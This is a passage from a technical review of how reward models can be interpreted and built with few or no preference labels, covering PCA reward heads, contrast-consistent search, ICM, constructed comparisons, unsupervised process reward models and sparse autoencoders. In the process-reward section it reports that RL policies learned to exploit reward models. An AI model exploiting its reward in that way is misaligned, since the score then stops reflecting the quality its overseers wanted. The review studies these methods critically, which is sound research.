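An eigenvalue of Σ is a variance and can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0. This holds even without the small-value approximation. Because log σ is concave, its average over centred data can't exceed its value at zero, so any non-zero head does worse than w = 0. Centring has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which a linear head would learn from.

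Fixing the length of w at 1, as Luo and colleagues do earlier in the derivation, does not repair the argument. To second order, the objective is then −log 2 − wᵀΣw/8. Its stationary points are the eigenvectors of Σ, but its maximum is at the eigenvector with the *smallest* variance, which is the last principal component.

Without centring, the same approximation gives a sensible answer:

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ

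Here Σ is E[zzᵀ] and I is the identity matrix. Along a component with eigenvalue s, the head's weight is 2(v · μ)/(s + 8λ). The labels determine the numerator. Because the variance is in the denominator, a component that varies more gets less weight than one with the same average difference that varies less. With a heavy penalty, w is nearly parallel to μ. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result that a reward head is a weighted average of difference vectors, since all the difference vectors have equal weight at the start of training from w = 0.

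The June 2025 revision of the paper repeats the derivation unchanged, although Luo and colleagues say there that the relationship is approximate and that PCA and preference learning are not equivalent. A better approximation would not fix the problem, which is the sign of a term. The method doesn't depend on the derivation, so its components may still be useful, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

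### A first component that predicts nothing

Suppose that, across many pairs, the chosen response is on average 0.5 units more helpful than the rejected one, with a variance of 0.25. The two responses are equally long on average, but the difference in length has a variance of 1. If the two differences are independent and normally distributed, people choose the more helpful response 84% of the time and the longer one 50% of the time. The first principal component is still length, because the difference in length has four times the variance.

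Multiplying the helpfulness coordinate of every activation by a constant can change the order of the principal components, even when the responses and the labellers' judgements stay the same.

| Helpfulness multiplied by | Helpfulness, not centred | Helpfulness, centred | Length | First component, not centred | First component, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | Length | Length |
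| 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 1 | Helpfulness | Length |
| 3 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 1 | Helpfulness | Helpfulness |

In the middle row, PCA ranks helpfulness first if it ignores the labels and second if it uses them to centre the data.

A reward head trained on the same pairs behaves differently. Without a penalty, its weights on helpfulness and length are (4, 0) at the original scale and (1.33, 0) after the tripling. The smaller weight on helpfulness exactly offsets the change of scale, so every prediction stays the same. PCA makes no such correction because it isn't fitted to predict anything. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* also points out, for chat models, that the direction of highest variance need not be the one that separates positive from negative examples. In its illustration of PCA on the activations themselves, the first component is nearly at right angles to the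 true direction.

PCA captures the most variance possible for a given number of directions. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which looks for a basis that people can interpret, uses PCA only as an upper bound to compare with the variance its own directions explain.

PCA also can't return correlated qualities as separate components, because its components must be uncorrelated with one another. If differences in helpfulness and length have equal variance and any positive correlation, the components are "more helpful and longer" and "more helpful but shorter", each at 45 degrees to the original axes.

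The scale of each axis isn't arbitrary in a real network, and reward training may well stretch the axes that affect the reward. Gradient descent adjusts the lower layers to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses, which can increase the variance along the reward direction, as in the last row of the table. The first principal component of the response differences might then be close to the model's reward direction.

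Luo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In both reward models they examine, the first component has the highest overall accuracy. On RewardBench, it scores 0.735 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, while a head trained on the same activations with preference labels scores 0.733. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores are 0.869 and 0.862. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes the first head as aligned with the majority preference. That may be true, but PCA may only be recovering what both networks had already learned from preference labels.

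### What the individual heads score

To find out what each head represents, Luo and colleagues tested all 100 heads on groups of examples that each concern one quality. Five groups come from the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo generated this dataset. Each item has a prompt, two responses and two criteria that rank the responses in opposite order. In one item, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses the effect on the food industry.

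When Pitis and colleagues tested models without giving them the criteria, every model scored close to 0.50 on the whole dataset, as the dataset's construction guarantees. A high score on the humour group shows that a head tends to rate responses written to be funny above responses written to meet some other criterion. A low score for an ordinary reward model isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may be reasonable to give the other criterion more weight.

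The table gives the results for the Gemma reward model. The "single head" is the head trained on preference labels. The last two columns show mixtures of heads, weighted using five labelled examples of the quality in question.

| Quality | Single head | Best of 100 PCA heads | Random heads, five examples | PCA heads, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.713 | 0.789 |
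| Narrative and storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.953 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Humour and entertainment | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.907 | 0.975 |
| Overall | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.848 | 0.900 |

The best head for humour scores 0.964, compared with 0.690 for the single head. Luo and colleagues conclude that different heads specialise in different qualities and are therefore interpretable.

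The comparison is biased towards the PCA heads, however. For each quality, the reported figure is the highest score among 100 heads, selected and scored on the same test examples, whereas the single head is scored only once. If 100 heads guessed independently at random on 80 examples, the best would score about 0.64. Including the negative of every component can raise the best score further, because reversing a head that is wrong 90% of the time gives one that is right 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report scores for weights chosen on the test set, but label them as upper bounds. For their 2-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, this bound was 93.1%, compared with 89.7% for weights fitted to ten examples per group.

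Chance alone can't explain a score of 0.964, so at least one of the components separates the funnier responses in this dataset from the less funny ones. Smaller gains, such as 0.885 against 0.817 for linguistic creativity, are harder to interpret. A convincing test would be to choose each head on half of the examples, score it on the other half, and repeat this with 100 random directions.

The heads are also less specialised than the table suggests. The head that scores best on humour ties for best on user-friendliness, and another head is best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues found that the weights the heads receive for storytelling correlate at about 0.87 with their weights for humour and for creativity. A "humour head" may therefore respond to something broader, such as a lively or informal style. On the safety part of RewardBench, the best PCA head from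 the Gemma model scored 0.745, below the single head's 0.759.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not inspect what each head represents and suggest that later work could automate this. The heads' names come only from the test categories, so a category for short paragraphs or exclamation marks would also have had a best-scoring head.

### What the random heads imply

The stronger evidence for the method comes from the mixtures, which Luo and colleagues fit with a few examples before testing. With five examples per quality, mixtures of PCA heads from the Gemma model reach 0.900 overall on RPR, up from 0.714 for the single head. When Luo and colleagues ran the same procedure with random directions, it reached 0.848, so 72% of the improvement is achievable without discovering any directions. For scientific rigour, random directions do as well as PCA, and for linguistic creativity, the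 random mixture beats the best individual PCA head.

The weighting formula helps to explain this. Take a component v and its negative, and let z̄ be the average difference vector of the labelled examples, after rescaling. The ratio of their two weights works out as

k(v) / k(−v) = exp(v · z̄)

If the labelled examples point along v on average, v gets more weight than −v, and the net contribution of these two directions to the reward points the same way as the examples' mean, z̄. The sum over all 50 pairs of directions is approximately the projection of z̄ onto the space that the components span, with less weight on components along which the examples vary a lot. The adapted head is therefore close to a concept direction computed from five labelled response pairs.

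Random heads allow a rougher version of the same calculation. Heads that happen to align with z̄ get more weight, so their weighted sum also partly aligns with it. In a 2,048-dimensional space, 100 random directions capture only about 5% of a typical vector's squared length. But projecting vectors onto them roughly preserves the angles between the vectors, which is enough to distinguish many humorous responses from the rest. The top principal components probably do better because they contain much more of the variation between responses. On this view, the concept comes from the labelled examples, and PCA helps by reducing the space enough that five examples can locate it.

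The advantage of PCA over random heads varies between networks. The next table gives overall accuracy with five labelled examples per quality on RPR and 15 per category on RewardBench. For the two reward models, the random-head accuracy is that of the better of two kinds of random head.

| Network | Test | Single head | Random heads | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
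| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RPR | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.830 |

PCA heads beat random ones in every row, so the components contribute something, but how much is uncertain because the random baseline is unstable. On RPR with the Gemma reward model, heads drawn from a uniform distribution score 0.848 and heads drawn from a Gaussian one score 0.771. With the Llama model, the Gaussian heads score higher, at 0.875 against 0.823. If both distributions are centred on zero, vectors drawn from them and rescaled to the same length are almost indistinguishable in thousands of dimensions, so the gap would mostly reflect which heads happened to be drawn. The standard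 deviations that Luo and colleagues report, about 0.02 to 0.04 for these scores, cover only the variation from the choice of labelled examples.

The single head is a weak baseline because it receives no examples of the quality it is tested on. The other trained baseline, Lee and colleagues' multi-head network, received examples but scored only 0.721 on RPR with the Gemma model. Its standard deviation was zero to three decimals across 20 different sets of examples, which suggests that its heads had all learned nearly the same function and that reweighting them changed nothing. Lee and colleagues warn that adaptation has no effect in this situation. Neither baseline shows what five examples could achieve without PCA. The obvious test would be to use the plain average of the five difference vectors directly as a reward head, but this comparison is missing.

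The chat model is the best test of PCA because it was not trained as a reward model, so its variance is less likely to reflect a reward direction. On RPR, random heads score 0.630, the single head scores 0.746, and PCA heads score 0.796. Luo and colleagues write that their method beats the single head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but these percentages match its gains over random heads. Its gains over the single head are 9.4% and 6.7%. PCA therefore does find a useful space in a network without a reward head, but most of the apparent 26% gain on RPR comes from the random heads' poor performance.

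## Can consistency or constructed comparisons replace preference labels?

Logical consistency alone can't replace preference labels, because a direction for almost any property of a text can satisfy it. Comparisons that researchers construct by damaging a good response work much better, as do labels that a pretrained model assigns for itself. Reward models trained in these ways match or beat conventional ones on some tests. But each yields a single overall score, and people still decide what that score should measure when they write the prompt or the rule for damaging responses.

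### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes using logic instead of labels to find which statements a language model represents as true, even when its output is false. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite readings.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
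2. Take the activation for each version. Subtract the average over all "Yes" versions from the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference within every pair would be the last word.
3. Fit a probe p(x) = σ(θ · h + b), which turns the normalised activation h into a probability that the statement is true.
4. Choose θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

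[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared term in brackets is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term is the confidence loss, which penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. If the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 for both, the loss is 0.25.

Swapping the two answers, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, also gives a loss of 0.05, so minimizing the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to determine the sign without labels in principle. The sign is critical in a reward model because a policy trained on a reversed reward would learn to write the worst responses. If the direction is accurate,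 a handful of labelled pairs should be enough to determine its sign.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model. The method still used a little human input. People wrote the questions and prompt templates, and Burns and colleagues used the labels to balance the datasets and choose the sign.

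### From yes-or-no questions to rankings

A reward model has to order many responses, not sort statements into true and false. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to this kind of task. The simplest version asks whether item A ranks above item B and applies the original loss to the "Yes" and "No" answers. This requires running the language model on every pair, so they also tried embedding each item once, with a prompt such as "The size of China is [MASK]", and giving it a score s. Their margin loss for two items is

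min{max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m)}

which simplifies to max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|). It is zero whenever the two scores are at least m apart, in either order. A triplet version asks that one of two items be clearly closer than the other to a third. A listwise version gives each item a set of scores for whether it reaches each rank, and requires these scores to add up as they would in a ranking without ties.

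The triplet version did best. On two small models (100 and 124 million parameters), the probes beat prompting across six datasets, which included countries ordered by size and product reviews ordered by stance. On a model with 7 billion parameters, probing and prompting performed more similarly.

The absolute accuracies in this work are inflated because the evaluation counts a reversed ranking as correct. Under this rule, a random ordering of five items gets about 66% of pairs right on average, not 50%. The same rule applies to the prompting baselines, so the comparison between methods is still fair.

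The criterion, such as size or stance, enters only through the prompt. The margin loss is lower for any direction that spreads the items out, whether or not it tracks the criterion.

### Many features are consistent

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any property that divides the questions into two groups, however arbitrary, some probe sorts the questions by that property and has zero loss under the original CCS loss function.

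Suppose that half of a set of film reviews end with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", at random. Each review appears in two versions, one calling it positive and one calling it negative. The following probe has a perfect score:

| Word at the end | Probability for "positive" version | Probability for "negative" version | Loss | Predicted sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
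| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative |

The probe's output does not depend on the content of the review. The theorem shows only that such probes exist. On real activations, a linear probe might be unable to represent them, or training might be unlikely to find them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With the extra words added, the unsupervised methods classified sentiment no better than chance. PCA and k-means clustering separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

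Farquhar and colleagues got a similar result with a more realistic distraction. They told the model that Alice is an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They caution that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. In another test, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies, without stating her answer to the current question. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics.

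These results suggest that CCS finds whichever feature is most salient, meaning the one that explains the most variation between the two versions. If so, its consistency loss contributes little to what it finds. PCA of the differences, which ignores consistency, agreed with CCS's predictions more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would explain. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Emmons, who calculated from the original results that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS.

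Every reward head meets the consistency requirement, even one that measures only length, because under the Bradley–Terry model the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A always add up to 1. Only the confidence loss can therefore distinguish between heads. It is smaller the further apart the two rewards are, so with the size of the head fixed, it favours directions along which paired responses differ a lot, much as PCA does.

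Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reports that CCS probes pick up a feature that several datasets share. However, many orthogonal probes achieve low loss and high accuracy, so it is unclear which of them, if any, corresponds to what the model believes. Probes with random weights also exceed 50% accuracy, so 50% is too low a baseline.

### Removing distractions by clustering

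*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how a word that appears in both versions of a pair can mislead a method that looks only at differences. CCS subtracts one average from all the "positive" versions. If the network represents "positive" slightly differently after "Banana" than after "Shed", the subtraction leaves a remainder that points in opposite directions for the two groups, as in the table above.

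Their remedy is to average the two activations in each pair, group these averages into clusters, and normalise each cluster separately. Each pair has one true version and one false one, so the difference between true and false should cancel out in the average. The clusters should therefore reflect distractions such as "Banana", and normalising them should not erase the direction for truth. The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B, with a probe trained on labels for comparison.

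| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and on three models they could not reproduce the result when Alice's opinion was only implied. The original experiments may therefore overstate how often the problem arises. However, clustering did not reduce sensitivity to prompts. Whichever normalisation they used, CCS accuracy on a set of true and false claims was 0.76 when the prompt introduced a careful professor and about 0.65 when it did not. Farquhar and colleagues expect such problems to persist because a model that can simulate many people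 will contain many consistent sets of beliefs besides its own.

In preference data, cluster normalisation would leave the length direction in place. Clustering removes distractions that both members of a pair share, but length and flattery usually differ between two responses, and a pair's average activation carries little information about which response is longer.

More recent evidence also supports the salience objection. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that salient distractions reduced the accuracy of every method it tested. On a dataset of political claims, all the methods except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even though the prompt was about whether each claim was correct. On a dataset of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as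 closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which makes much more use of what a pretrained model has learned. ICM searches for a set of labels that make sense together, rather than for a direction in the activations, and then trains a reward model on those labels in the ordinary way.

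For each pair of responses, the model reads a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the label is true or false. The score for a whole set of labels is

U = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where y_i is the label of example x_i and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label after seeing the rest. It is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model already has. A contradiction occurs when, for instance, the labels say both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.

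The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape poor early choices, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

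Consistency plays a modest but necessary role. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of the method's success, but when they removed consistency on Alpaca, a dataset of paired assistant responses, the search almost always gave every example the same label. On Alpaca, ICM reached 68.0%, a model trained on human labels 65.5%, and CCS 53.0% even with its best layer and sign. Noise in the human training labels probably explains some of the human baseline's weakness, because those labels came from one annotator per pair, whereas the test labels were a majority vote of four.

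Wen and colleagues then trained reward models on Anthropic's Claude models and tested them on RewardBench. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM had about ten times as many pairs in this comparison, which is relevant when labels are scarce and unlabelled pairs are plentiful. When both methods had 5,000 pairs, ICM was slightly ahead with Haiku and behind with Sonnet. Much of ICM's deficit with Sonnet came from two difficult test sets, one of hard chat comparisons and one of mathematics, where the reward model trained on human labels scored 0.66 and most of the others were close to chance.

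The two kinds of reward model were also used to train assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate production reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, gave the assistants about the same average score. The assistant trained with the reward model that used no human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

ICM fails when the model doesn't already have the right concept. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and prompted the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. A partial mismatch between the model's concept and the right one would be harder to notice. Wen and colleagues also flipped correct labels at random until their accuracy matched ICM's, and models trained on these labels did worse than models trained on ICM's. ICM's mistakes therefore seem to follow the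 model's existing concept of a good response. If pretraining biased that concept, as with the preference for "Love" or "Freedom" that Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced to pretrained models, the new labels would probably reproduce the bias.

### Constructing the worse response

Another option is to make one response worse on purpose, so that nobody has to judge the pair. Li and colleagues use such pairs to train their linear head on a frozen vision-language model. Their program can change one fact in a caption, shuffle the caption's clauses, replace its ending, or substitute the caption of another image. For pictures, it edits the prompt and generates an image from each version with the same random seed.

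On VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models for images and text, the head on the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. With the network frozen, training the head on edited captions worked better than training it on the same number of pairs from an existing preference dataset. However, on another benchmark the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 4.7 points higher when prompted to judge the responses in words, so the linear head misses some of the information the network can use.

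The choice of edits determines what the head learns, as expected if the head is a weighted average of the pairs' difference vectors. When the worse caption always came from another image, the head separated 99% of its training pairs but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. It had learned differences in length and style. Li and colleagues also trained a head on human captions paired with model-written ones. It scored 36%, well below chance, and tended to select captions that described things not in the picture. Changing a single word keeps the author and style the same, and usually the length too.

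The clearest experiment split the edits by how much each one lowered the similarity between image and caption according to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One head was trained on the edits that lowered it most and another on those that lowered it least. The two heads scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%). But on VL-RewardBench, one head was right on 78.4% of hallucination comparisons and 56.8% of reasoning comparisons, and the other on 72.0% and 63.4%. Two heads can therefore have similar benchmark averages while rewarding different things.

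Benchmark accuracy also did not predict how useful a head was for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Li and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt. On difficult questions where the most common answer was often wrong, the 2-billion-parameter head beat majority voting by 10.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter head beat it by 7.2, although the larger head had the higher benchmark score. Picking the response to which the model assigned the highest probability, which requires no training, gained 9.2 points. On captioning, no head trained on edits reduced hallucination below the level of the model's ordinary output.

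Replacing the artificial mistakes with the model's own did help. Li and colleagues used automatic checks to sort the model's responses into correct and incorrect ones, then trained the same kind of head on 3,462 of these pairs. The share of captions that mentioned absent objects fell by 5.1 points, but accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped to 61.5%, from 66.9% for the 2-billion-parameter head trained on edits. The captioning gain is narrower than it sounds, because the same check labelled the captions and measured success. These checks also need reference data, such as which objects are in a picture, even though nobody compares the responses.

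### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final response. Its training data normally record where the first mistake occurs, which is expensive to annotate. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) instead locates the first mistake using a language model's next-token probabilities.

They insert a plus sign after each step assumed correct and a minus sign after the assumed first mistake, then add up the log-probabilities the model gives these signs. Suppose the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after three steps, and the minus sign the remaining probability each time. Placing the first mistake at step 2 scores log 0.9 + log 0.7 ≈ −0.46, whereas assuming no mistake scores log 0.9 + log 0.3 + log 0.6 ≈ −1.82. A first mistake at step 2 is therefore more plausible than no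 mistake.

Like ICM, the method judges many examples together. The model reads a batch of solutions in sequence, using the proposed marks on earlier solutions as examples for later ones. The score can be misleadingly high when every solution has the same label, a failure similar to ICM's, so Gadetsky and colleagues add a correction. They then train the process reward model to propose mistakes that score well.

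On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first mistake in a solution, this training raised the F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on correct and faulty solutions) from 49.8 to 58.3 on school-level problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest ones, compared with the same language model judging each solution separately. In best-of-8 selection on three mathematics benchmarks, the unsupervised model averaged 60.1% and its supervised counterpart 60.0%. All ten process reward models in this comparison, most of them supervised, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test could hardly have shown a difference between supervised and unsupervised training.

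The reinforcement learning results are more informative. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on the supervised model's scores collapsed within 50 steps because the policy learned to exploit them. Training on the unsupervised model's scores finished without this problem. With the more general Qwen2.5-7B, policies exploited both reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't established why the unsupervised one is more robust. Their method uses no step labels, but it still relies on some human input because the language model that supplies the probabilities had already been instruction-tuned.

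In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) produce step labels by having a model check each step several times and combining the verdicts. A policy trained with the resulting reward model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on whether its final answers were correct. These researchers, too, had to deal with policies that exploited the reward.

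### One direction without its components

All these methods produce one number for each statement, response or step. In the toy reward model from the first section, they might recover the reward head (1.0, 0.5) without showing that it combines a direction for helpfulness with one for length. Neither consistency nor mutual predictability favours those two directions over a rotated pair.

Searching for additional directions doesn't obviously solve this. Roger found many probes at right angles to one another, and each separated true statements from false ones, so they look more like alternative versions of truth than like its components.

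Separate comparisons can produce separate directions. For example, one could train one head on captions with the wrong number and another on captions with the wrong colour. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest running ICM once for each written principle that an assistant should follow. But people would still be choosing the components in advance, as they did for ArmoRM, and only the labelling would take less work. Some components would also be harder to isolate than colour, which a line of code can swap. Even a careful writer would find it difficult to make a response less tactful without changing its length, accuracy or tone.

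## What do sparse autoencoders find inside a reward model?

Sparse autoencoders find features that respond to particular kinds of text and change the reward when researchers remove them. Many of the best-documented features are superficial. In one early open reward model, for example, web addresses lowered the score and an added "Thank you. No problem!" raised it. Removing the features behind these effects usually undid only part of them, so the features don't fully explain the score. But sparse autoencoders do provide separate directions for many properties that nobody chose in advance, which the methods in the previous section did not.

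### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation. The list is long, often 16,000 or 32,000 features for an activation of 4,096 numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version as

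f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. The vectors d_i, each of length 1, make up the dictionary, and b_dec is a fixed starting point to which the decoder adds the active features. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. The dictionary vectors need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller.

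The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. For example, if there is one feature with true strength 1 and λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, where f is the autoencoder's estimate. This loss is lowest at f = 0.5, half the true strength. In a reward model, shrinkage would understate how much each feature contributes to the score.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' remedy is the gated autoencoder, in which one part of the encoder, the gate, determines which features are on, and another estimates how strong they are. The penalty applies only to the gate. Because an on/off switch has no useful gradient, they penalise the number that feeds the switch, and add a third loss term that requires those numbers to reconstruct the activation too. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features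 for similar reconstruction quality.

A simpler option is to fix the number of active features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest feature strengths and set the rest to zero, so the reconstruction loss is the only main term in training. However, many features stop responding to any input during training. In the paper's tests, this happened to up to 90% of features without countermeasures, but to only 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features with them.

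None of the three losses depends on the reward, so a dictionary may use most of its entries for properties that don't affect the score and miss a subtle one that does. PCA has the same weakness. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary with k = 1 could give every activation its own entry, which would reconstruct everything perfectly but reveal no structure.

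### From features to the reward

Let ε be the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that h = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i + ε. Substituting this into r = w_r · h + b gives

r = Σ f_i (w_r · d_i) + (w_r · b_dec + b) + w_r · ε

The middle term is the same for every response. If the last term is small, this leaves the formula in Nadaf's *reward-lens*:

r ≈ Σ f_i (w_r · d_i) + constant

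This is the sum from the first section, with dictionary vectors as the directions. Nadaf calls w_r · d_i the feature's reward alignment. Anyone with the reward head can compute it for a whole dictionary without running any text through the model.

This example uses the toy reward head from the first section, w_r = (1.0, 0.5) with b = 0.2, and a dictionary of three features: "helpful", (1, 0); "long", (0, 1); and "repetitive", (−0.8, 0.6). Repetition makes a response longer and less helpful, and the "repetitive" feature's reward alignment is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5. A typical response is represented by b_dec = (1, 1), so the constant is 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. Response D has the activation (0.2, 2.1), and response E has (2.6, 1.5).

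| Feature | Reward alignment | Strength in D | Contribution to D | Strength in E | Contribution to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Long | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Repetitive | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | 1.70 | | 1.70 |
| Not reconstructed | | | 0 | | 0.10 |
| **Reward** | | | **1.45** | | **3.55** |

E scores 2.1 higher than D. Helpfulness accounts for 1.5 of this and D's repetition for 0.5, while length contributes nothing because it is the same for both responses. The remaining 0.1 comes from the part of E's activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

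D has more than one exact description because there are three directions in a two-dimensional space. Strengths of 0.67 for "helpful" and 1.83 for "repetitive" give the same activation and reward as the strengths in the table, but they describe D as a fairly helpful response that repeats itself a lot. The description in the table has a lower L1 penalty because its strengths add up to 1.5 instead of 2.5, but a limit of two active features would allow either description. The choice of sparsity rule can therefore affect the explanation, much as the choice of rotation did earlier.

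The formula is exact only at the layer that feeds into the head. Even there, it may need a correction, because most language models rescale the final activation just before the head. Llama models divide the activation by a measure of its overall size. If the autoencoder is applied before this rescaling, all of a response's contributions must be divided by a number that differs between responses.

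The formula is also exact only up to the reconstruction error, which may matter more than its size suggests because the reconstruction loss treats errors in all directions alike, while the reward depends on errors along w_r. A good reconstruction score can be misleading in language models too. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure of preserved performance, but the resulting language model was only as good as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

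At earlier layers, where the dot product with w_r can be misleading, researchers can instead remove a feature (ablation), run the rest of the network, and record the change in reward. Doing this for every feature is slow. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once, multiplying each feature's strength f_i by d_i · g, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the activation at that layer. At the last layer, g equals w_r, so the estimate is f_i (w_r · d_i).

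Nadaf proposed testing whether a few features account for most of the reward in a real reward model, but had not yet run this experiment. The evidence so far comes mainly from ablation at earlier layers.

### First attempts on small language models

The first experiments with sparse autoencoders in this area looked for traces of the reward inside the model being trained. In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune versions of Pythia, a family of small language models. In one setup, the reward came from a script that added up people's emotional ratings of individual words ("happy" might earn 4 points and "sad" lose 3). In another, it came from a sentiment classifier. These experiments had no reward model with a head to inspect.

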